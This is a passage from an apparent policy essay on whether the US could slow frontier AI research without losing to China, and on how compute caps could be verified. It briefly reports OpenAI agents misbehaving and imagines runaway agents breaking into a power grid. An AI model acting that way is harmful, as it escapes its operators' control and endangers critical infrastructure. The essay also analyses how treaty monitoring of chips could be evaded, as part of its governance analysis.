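Avi Parrack (2026) turned this idea into an argument for pacing in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He assumes pacing would be good for safety and asks only whether it would be safe for America. His example is a limit on how much compute laboratories may use for research. He calls his analysis preliminary.

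Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He therefore estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, if both laboratories start with equally good AI.

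Those two numbers imply that research speed grows roughly as the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. An American laboratory that gave up half its research compute would still have 1.75 times as much as its Chinese rival and would work about 1.3 times as fast. It could cut its research compute to 29 per cent of its present level before the two were equally fast. That break-even point doesn't depend on the square root, because two laboratories with the same compute should be about equally fast whatever the relationship between compute and speed. If Parrack has overestimated how much compute helps, America's research advantage is smaller, but cutting compute would also slow its research less.

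His figure of 3.5 may be too low. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba would be closer to Anthropic, but if the Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 is right, an American laboratory could give up much more.

The same advantage affects how much AI each country can put to work. If China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research, it has 0.5 left for everything else. If America has 9 units and one American laboratory matches China's research effort, America has 8.5 left, or 17 times as much. The figure of 17 assumes that only one laboratory matches China, though Parrack writes as though each leading laboratory could. If three did, the ratio would be 15, which hardly affects his argument.

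He imagines using the spare chips to run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. That would help if the two countries' models were about equally good, as he assumes. If a better attacker could find flaws that all the defenders missed, the extra defenders would help much less, and the lead in models would matter more than the number of copies.

Parrack also suggests that pacing might cause no delay. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. However, America as a whole lost less time than OpenAI did, because Anthropic and Google could keep working while OpenAI stopped. A limit on every laboratory would slow all of them.

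### Copying, stealing and following

Chinese laboratories have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months despite having far less compute, partly because they learn from American models. One way is distillation, or training on those models' answers. ChinaTalk describes a campaign by Alibaba that collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Chinese companies can also wait for new methods to become public, or buy training material for much less a few months after American companies paid full price. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream.

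The Institute for Progress estimates from the past relationship between compute and ability that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves roughly the gap that people observe. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese laboratories gain somewhat more than 6.5 months by following the leader, since distillation is only one of the ways they benefit.

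These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much slowing down would shorten the lead. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute corresponds to a little over three months. If American laboratories halved their compute and everything else stayed the same, they would eventually lose about three months of their lead.

Following also gets harder when the leader slows down. If American laboratories kept each new model private for six extra months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the lead and might lengthen it, while limits on compute would shrink the lead without eliminating it. The newsletter essay *America First* points out a tension in what some critics say, because if Chinese progress depends on copying American models, slowing America alone may slow both countries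 without any treaty. But this works only while China is behind. A laboratory that catches up has nobody left to copy and must advance through its own research, which is why its compute matters so much.

American companies have begun to make distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious customers. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers can collect 90 to 99 per cent less data, but it expects them to find ways round these measures. Resellers in China already sell access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding the reasoning does less to protect coding ability, because customers have to see the code and can test whether it works. Chinese companies seem to have copied coding ability most, and AI needs that skill to help build its successors.

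Theft is a greater threat, because a thief who takes a model's trained parameters gets all of its abilities at once. Citing a 2024 RAND study, Parrack says the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state and would probably need help. Brundage also thinks they are far from ready. A theft could wipe out a seven-month lead overnight, but the thief would have no more chips than before, so America could still run many more copies of the stolen model than China could.

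Jason Matheny told the Senate in 2023 that better security was the strongest argument for a pause, and Parrack agrees that pacing would give laboratories time to improve their security. But a limit on research compute would not by itself make them use the time that way.

### What would reverse the result

A longer version of Parrack's article, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers whether his argument would fail if China pooled its compute, export controls broke down, or America lost its lead by accident. The first two can be tested with his own figures. The table uses the square-root rule to show how fast an American laboratory would work compared with its largest Chinese rival, where 1 means the two are equally fast.

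| Chinese rival's research compute | American laboratory at full research compute | At half |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Twice as much | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Three times as much | 1.1 | 0.8 |

If the rival's compute doubled while America's stayed the same, an American laboratory that had given up half its compute would be slightly slower than the rival. Beijing could double the rival's compute without obtaining more chips by ordering two equally large companies to work together. If Washington noticed in time, it could relax its limit or, if antitrust law allowed, let American companies pool their compute.

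More chips would have the same effect, and China can smuggle them, rent them in other countries or make its own. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, trained partly on restricted American chips in places such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations unfounded. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would remain behind in 2027 and 2028 because it lacks the Dutch machines that print the most advanced circuits. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese rivals, describes a plausible 2028 in which Washington leaves gaps in its export controls and Chinese companies catch up.

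America also needs electricity to run its chips, and The Cipher Brief's article says China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. But Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American technology companies will spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for the main Chinese ones. At that rate, America's advantage in chips would not disappear soon, so a doubling relative to America is more likely to come from pooling or a change in export policy than from ordinary growth.

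Research that speeds itself up makes a lead in models more valuable, as Brose says, but it also makes compute more valuable, because AIs that do research run on chips. In the earlier example, the leader needed 22½ months to build four generations. A laboratory that took 1.9 times as long would need almost 43, so an American laboratory working at the leader's pace could start about 20 months later and still finish the fourth generation first. The result would reverse if China began with a better model or stole one halfway through, or if a single clever idea turned out to matter more than many experiments. Parrack's estimate of 1.9 assumes equally good AI on both sides, and that assumption would be the first to fail once one side's research starts to accelerate.

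America could lose its lead if it misjudged how close China was. Epoch's comparison can't detect a model that a Chinese laboratory or China's army is keeping secret, and Washington might discover it only when somebody used it. A country that slows down keeps its chips and can speed up again, which gives it some protection against such a surprise, but less if the rival can pull away in a few weeks.

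Parrack's argument does not extend to a complete halt, because a laboratory that does no research gets no speed from its chips. If American laboratories stopped and Chinese ones continued at 1/1.9 of the earlier American speed, the Chinese laboratories would need about 13 months to close the current seven-month gap, and probably less, since they could still learn from the last American models. On these figures, the United States would still be ahead after halting alone for six months, though perhaps only just, but would lose its lead if it halted for two years. The prohibition on superintelligence that advocates proposed in 2025 has no end date, so the United States could not keep to it alone for long without expecting to be overtaken.

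## Whether rival states would agree to limits

A prohibition lasting years would therefore need China to join. Scott Bessent ruled that out when he said that China won't pause, but Washington has never publicly proposed a joint pause to China. The evidence for his forecast comes partly from what China's leaders say and do about AI, and partly from how hostile states handled earlier weapons that frightened both sides.

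### What China is trying to build

China's national plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through science, industry, public services and government. The plan's targets are for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and it includes no date for building superintelligence. It is unclear how officials will measure adoption.

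China's public spending on AI is modest by American standards. A national AI fund that began in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. Goldman Sachs expects the main Chinese technology companies to spend less than a seventh as much as their American counterparts in 2026. These sums don't look like a Manhattan Project, although they wouldn't include spending on a secret military programme.

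President Xi Jinping talks about AI mainly as something to share. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and urged other countries to take advantage of open-source models. A leader who expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to encourage giving models away, but free and cheap models are also a good way for a company in second place to win customers. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was charging $3.96 for an amount of generated text that cost $20 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

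Helen Toner, who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that she saw little sign that China's Communist Party leaders shared Silicon Valley's belief that human-level AI was close. She accepted that the United States and China were competing but, like Jason Furman, questioned whether the contest had a finish line.

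Three researchers at her own centre, William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou, read the evidence differently. In a 2025 study of Wuhan, they argued that China is pursuing human-level AI by another route, in which systems learn from factories, vehicles and city services as well as from text. If they are right, deploying AI is partly a way to build more powerful AI. Some Chinese companies are also open about their ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the goal. Official documents are harder to interpret because the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI.

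China's willingness to accept limits depends heavily on what it is racing to achieve with AI. If its leaders mainly want AI in factories and hospitals, they would give up fairly little by limiting the training of the most powerful models, and they might agree to do so. But leaders who don't expect superintelligence also have no strong reason to let in foreign inspectors to prevent it. A limit on frontier training also wouldn't satisfy every defence planner. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, and it could do much of this with existing models.

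China's leaders could also change their minds quickly. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes what happened after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Researchers had long suspected that models would improve if they used more computing power to reason before answering, and o1 confirmed this. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. If an American laboratory came visibly close to superintelligence, that might likewise persuade Beijing to pursue it too. Washington would probably find it easier to get a limit on superintelligence before then, while China still had no large programme to give up.

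### Who gains from talk of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the two researchers who warned about such talk in 2018. In 2026, he and his co-authors argued that the story of a race with China serves American companies. There is plenty of evidence that companies use it. Arbel and Tokson cite a campaign for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The head of a technology trade group called the ban important in the race against China, and advertisements warned that China might get the upper hand. A company that dislikes dealing with fifty sets of state rules would want such a ban even without competition from China.

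The story also affects how officials weigh safety. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, who said when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not quite do what its makers intend.

The rivalry could be real even if people profit from warning about it. Arms manufacturers profited from warnings about the Soviet Union, which did have thousands of nuclear warheads. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim against other evidence, and the evidence here better supports a competition in products, chips and military uses than a Chinese sprint to superintelligence. The US government doesn't consistently act as though it were in a sprint either. Toner pointed out that the Trump administration had cut science funding and discouraged skilled immigrants, though foreign-born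 people start about half of America's top new companies.

### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

China's first public response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only obstruct global governance of AI. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Beijing also spoke of a "Cold War playbook".

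Two days later Qi quoted several Chinese analysts who thought Amodei and the officials opposing him both wanted to keep China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would slow down, since "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. These analysts suspect American companies of citing safety to avoid competition. Western critics also distrust the companies' motives, but suspect them of using the AI race as an argument against regulation.

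Their suspicion of Amodei is understandable, since his plan combined an agreement with China with tighter limits on the chips it could buy. Beijing's response is therefore good evidence that it will reject a slowdown that keeps it in second place, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally, as Plan A would require. Guo himself called for AI that develops for everyone's benefit, which could describe almost any policy.

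### A dialogue with two names

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two sides announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

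The United States and China announced their AI dialogue under different names. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also claimed both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump uses that term for all AI because he dislikes the word "artificial", so the name doesn't mean that the two governments had agreed to discuss machines that surpass humans.

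An incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's runaway agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a way to tell Beijing it had not ordered an attack. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and who would answer at each end. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Toner told Wiblin that Beijing uses such contacts as a bargaining chip because it knows Washington usually wants them more.

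Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on having "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

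The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry did not mention any specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA notes that Bessent's rule does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If Beijing accepts Bessent's rule, it would cover much more than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

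The dialogue was also due to resume in November, on the 27th according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which named Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the September session. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposed a similar subject, what developers should have to do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place on the 27th or what came of it.

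Neither country has accepted any limit on what it may train, and Washington has been more openly opposed to one. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump told other leaders that America opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

American diplomats have their own reasons for doubt. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would stop stealing trade secrets from American companies. Toner said the consensus was that the thefts stopped but resumed within months, although the security company FireEye recorded a fall in Chinese break-ins that began before the deal and lasted into 2016. She also said that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 AI talks in Geneva, while China sent specialists in handling Americans.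 China has since included AI in its trade talks, under a vice-premier, so it probably takes the subject more seriously now. But a promise like the one in 2015, with no agreed way to verify it, would not satisfy a defence planner.

### Why arms control is rare

Two rival states could both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they seldom do. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) offer an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. A state will accept a limit only if it can see that its rival is complying. To prove that it is, the rival has to reveal a lot about its forces, which may help an enemy attack it. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would expose cheating without making the inspected state unsafe.

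Suppose a country has 100 missile shelters and may be hiding five forbidden missiles, each in a separate shelter. Inspectors who open 20 shelters at random have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they open 40, the chance rises to 93 per cent, but the other side then knows what is in 40 of the shelters and could aim its own missiles at the ones that hold missiles. A country that relied on those shelters for its survival might refuse the inspections even if it wasn't hiding anything.

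Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. They calculate that these three contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the end of 1991 but obstructed the United Nations inspectors who came to confirm this. It feared, with some reason, that they were helping its enemies. American intelligence agencies used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, and American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings in December 1998.

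Engineers can sometimes make it easier for rival states to agree to limits. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. The designers wanted to let Soviet satellites count the missiles from time to time without revealing which shelters held them. President Reagan cancelled the plan before anyone could try it.

Arms control for AI looks difficult on this account. An inspector who could confirm what a data centre was training might also learn how to copy the model or where to sabotage it, and under MAIM, rivals would be preparing such sabotage. In a 2023 article, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that arms control is hardest when a technology is used throughout the economy and inspectors struggle to tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Both conditions apply to AI. Whether instruments could prove compliance while revealing very little is largely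 an engineering question.

### Three treaties compared

Advocates and critics both cite the arms-control record, and it contains examples to suit either side.

| Treaty | What it limited | What inspectors could check | Who cheated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons in all but five member states | Declared nuclear material, and more sites in states that accepted stricter rules after 1997 | Iraq, Libya and North Korea | Nine nuclear-armed states today |
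| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Nothing | The Soviet Union | No state openly keeps such weapons |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Bases, the destruction of missiles, and the gates of one factory on each side, until 2001 | Russia, according to the United States | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, and the treaty ended in 2019 |

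The Biological Weapons Convention is the critics' best example. After Moscow joined, its secret weapons programme grew and employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to make medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. The convention had no inspections that could have shown him they were complying.

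Negotiators tried in the late 1990s to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well. An AI company would have similar objections to letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

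As with AI, the equipment used to make biological weapons also has peaceful uses, and private companies own much of it. But frontier data centres should be easier to monitor for now, because a weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building. The larger difference, which Aschenbrenner raised, is how much a state can gain by cheating. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme did not let Moscow dominate a nuclear-armed United States, but a secret, controllable superintelligence might give a state that power. AI inspectors would therefore need to catch the kind of cheating that the world survived in the 1970s.

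The missile treaty is more encouraging. It eliminated the missiles that NATO had decided to deploy after Helmut Schmidt's warning, and their Soviet equivalents. Soviet negotiators had walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived, and that winter it would have been reasonable to predict that Moscow would never agree. Four years later, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it accepted foreign inspectors at its missile bases. Supporters of racing can also cite the treaty, since the United States had missiles to bargain away only because it had built them first.

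Inspection under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked partly because it exposed so little. The missiles were about to be scrapped, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union lost much by revealing where they were, and both kept submarines and long-range missiles that could still destroy the other. Because the treaty banned the whole class, finding a single new missile would have been enough to prove cheating. American monitors lived outside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, without needing to see everything inside the plant.

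The regular inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The treaty had kept these missiles out of Europe for more than two decades. If AI researchers needed ten years to solve the control problem, an agreement that lasted that long and then failed would still have given them enough time.

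Of the three treaties, this one is the most like a US-China pause in that two rivals limited themselves as well as others. It is the least like one in what it limited, because medium-range missiles have no economic use and can't be copied as AI models can. The same large AI model can write software for a bank and look for flaws in a rival's power grid. The negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore have to limit something they could count, such as chips or large data centres, and accept that this measures danger only roughly.

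### A non-proliferation treaty for AI

Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which Washington would negotiate safety principles with China and other powers. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* replies that the original treaty didn't work. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when it came into force, and four more have acquired them since. The article argues that most of America's allies did without the bomb because they trusted the United States to defend them, and that South Korea and Japan are now reconsidering because they trust it less. In its view, Washington cannot offer similar protection against constant cyberattacks. It adds that an AI treaty would come too late, because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight AI model to break into Taiwanese government websites.

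The count of four makes the treaty look a little less effective than it was. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and Israel had probably built its first bombs before the treaty opened for signature. North Korea is the only country that joined, left and then tested a weapon. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them, which makes 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war with each other, compared with 300 pairs if there were 25.

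American protection surely explains part of this, but it worked alongside the treaty. When South Korea began a weapons programme in the 1970s, Washington pressed it both to ratify the treaty and to drop plans to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium. The treaty gave American officials a standard to point to and inspectors to check the result. The hacking of Taiwan is a problem for a treaty meant to keep hacking tools from spreading, but it matters less to whether governments could still limit the training of much stronger models.

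The treaty is a poor model for a US-China pause because it did very little to restrain the countries that were ahead, a reason the Free Beacon doesn't mention. Those countries promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, and the combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from about 38,000 warheads in 1970 to more than 60,000 in 1986. A similar treaty on AI might help the United States and China keep dangerous systems from everyone else, while leaving the two countries free to race each other.

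Boaz Barak thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty was worth having despite its unfairness, and a supporter of an AI treaty could likewise argue that partial success would be enough. In an invented example, if five separate projects to build superintelligence each had an independent 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 41 per cent. A treaty that stopped four of them would reduce this to 10 per cent, even if one country cheated and continued the fifth. That would be a large gain for anyone who mainly fears loss of control, but the cheating country would have a 90 per cent chance of building a superintelligence that nobody else had. A government that feared this outcome more than the catastrophe might prefer no treaty.

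## Whether limits could be checked and enforced as AI spreads

Governments that agreed to limit AI would still need a way to catch anyone who broke the agreement. Roussel and colleagues, who argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, concede that it might be infeasible if nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors would have to find the computers used to train AI and keep up with better training methods, because a model that needs a huge data centre this year may need only a small one in five years.

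### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's treaty is one of the most detailed plans for a long halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its 15 articles with commentary. The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs, and groups of chips by comparison with the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022.

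| What somebody wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Train a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Train a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an older model further | Prohibited |
| Keep chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Only at a declared site that inspectors can visit |

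These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover training an equivalent model, even though R1 was already ten months old when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. People could keep using existing models, and the authorities could make exceptions for uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars. The chip limit would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone with that many could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

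The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Countries would have 120 days to find and declare their large groups of chips, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval for each training run above 10²² FLOP. If the inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

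Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, training it across scattered sites, and designing better AI chips. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 such researchers.

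A suspected breach would lead to the following steps:

1. The accused country has five days to explain itself.
2. If its accuser is not satisfied, the council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
3. Other countries can respond with trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
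4. As a last resort, they can sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or attack its hardware with military force. Members promise not to retaliate against such actions if they are proportionate.

A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips first. It could still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence.

The council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Between the two superpowers, the agreement therefore relies on the same threat of sabotage as MAIM, since any member with credible evidence may act without waiting for the council. The agreement would still give both countries much better information than spying alone. American inspectors would already be working at China's declared data centres, and Washington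 would learn something if Beijing expelled them or vetoed a visit.

The annual limit also means that if intelligence agencies identified 100 suspicious sites in one country, inspectors would need five years to visit them all.

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, or stop production if they lost track. China's own chip industry is an exception, and it would probably grow under export controls.

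Chips that companies have already sold are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, report that Epoch AI had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular data centres, though it was looking only for large ones and could not demand sales records. Governments could, and Plan A predicts that they would find 98.5 per cent of all chips.

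Even that might not be enough. If the total is 20.2 million, the missing 1.5 per cent is about 300,000 chips. If they were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could do 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's cap, in about four days by the draft's assumptions about speed. In practice the missing chips would probably belong to many owners, but some might be held together. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Inspectors would therefore need to know whether one government held a large group of the missing chips, even if the missing percentage was small.

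Satellites help with the biggest sites, which need conspicuous cooling equipment and power lines. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The draft's figures show how the difficulty grows as sites get smaller:

| Size of site in H100s | Time to do 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Hard to hide |
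| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy to find |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |

Electricity use can point to large suspicious buildings, but many honest businesses use just as much. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody had turned one into a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would raise a false alarm.

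A visit can settle whether a building is a data centre, because the inside is unmistakable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established but invasive. It also covers a newer and much less invasive method, in which a trusted computer sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the computer. This would be a good way to check that a registered chip had not moved, but it can't find an unregistered chip or show what a chip is doing.

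Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training came to need less computing power, enforcement would first fail at finding hidden chips. They are more optimistic about chips that inspectors have found, since a guard can always cut the power. They also point out that governments that tracked all new chip production would need to search for old chips only once, when the agreement began, and that any chips still hidden would gradually wear out. But better training methods could easily outweigh the loss of those chips, because a threefold gain each year multiplies what a chip can do by 243 in five years.

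### Finding out what the chips are doing

A declared data centre may be running an old model for customers or training a forbidden new one. Software can often distinguish the two from signals such as network traffic and how heavily the chips are working. Ansari cites tests in which such software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the operators were not trying to fool it. He found no systematic tests in which they were.

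Engineers could build a meter into the chip to count its operations and stop it at a limit. One design would add 10,000 security circuits to each chip and use less than 1 per cent of its area. Today's chips already count many of their own operations, but their makers added those counters to find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari judges that purpose-built meters still need research. He cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. He thinks a realistic standard is hardware that reveals tampering, as the seals at nuclear sites do, rather than hardware that makes tampering impossible.

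Separate equipment might be quicker. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimate that engineers might design and install checks outside the chip after as little as several months of focused work. Rival states could also examine such equipment more easily, because it doesn't need the most advanced and secretive factories. The checks would work roughly like this:

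1. Equipment on the data centre's network computes a short code from each piece of data that passes through. The code reveals nothing about the data, but changing the data would change the code.
2. The owner declares what jobs the chips ran.
3. Inspectors pick some of the jobs, and the owner supplies the original data to a separate data centre that both countries built and guard.
4. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes, check the job against the rules and report only whether it passed.

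*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would still need to check that data had no other way in or out.

If a country falsified 1 per cent of its declared jobs, inspectors who checked 300 jobs at random would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one falsified job, without reading anyone's messages or copying a model. This would ease much of the fear of spying that made Iraq obstruct its inspectors. But no one has yet tested the method against a hostile government. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six layers of verification and says that the engineering problems need significant progress before states could rely on them.

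Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expected only limited verification even after five years. If they are right, Washington and Beijing could check a cap on frontier training more easily than they could check Scott Bessent's rule on military AI.

They deliberately assumed that developers would learn to train large models across many sites, and that better methods would quickly reduce the compute needed. They concluded that verification could still work if it covered small data centres as well as large ones. That is reasonable for a declared small data centre, but their network equipment can't monitor one that inspectors haven't found.

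### Models that anyone can download

Part of the critics' point about a decentralised world is technical and doesn't depend on anyone's politics. AI spreads because people copy finished models, link distant computers and find cheaper ways to train new ones. Each of these affects limits on AI differently.

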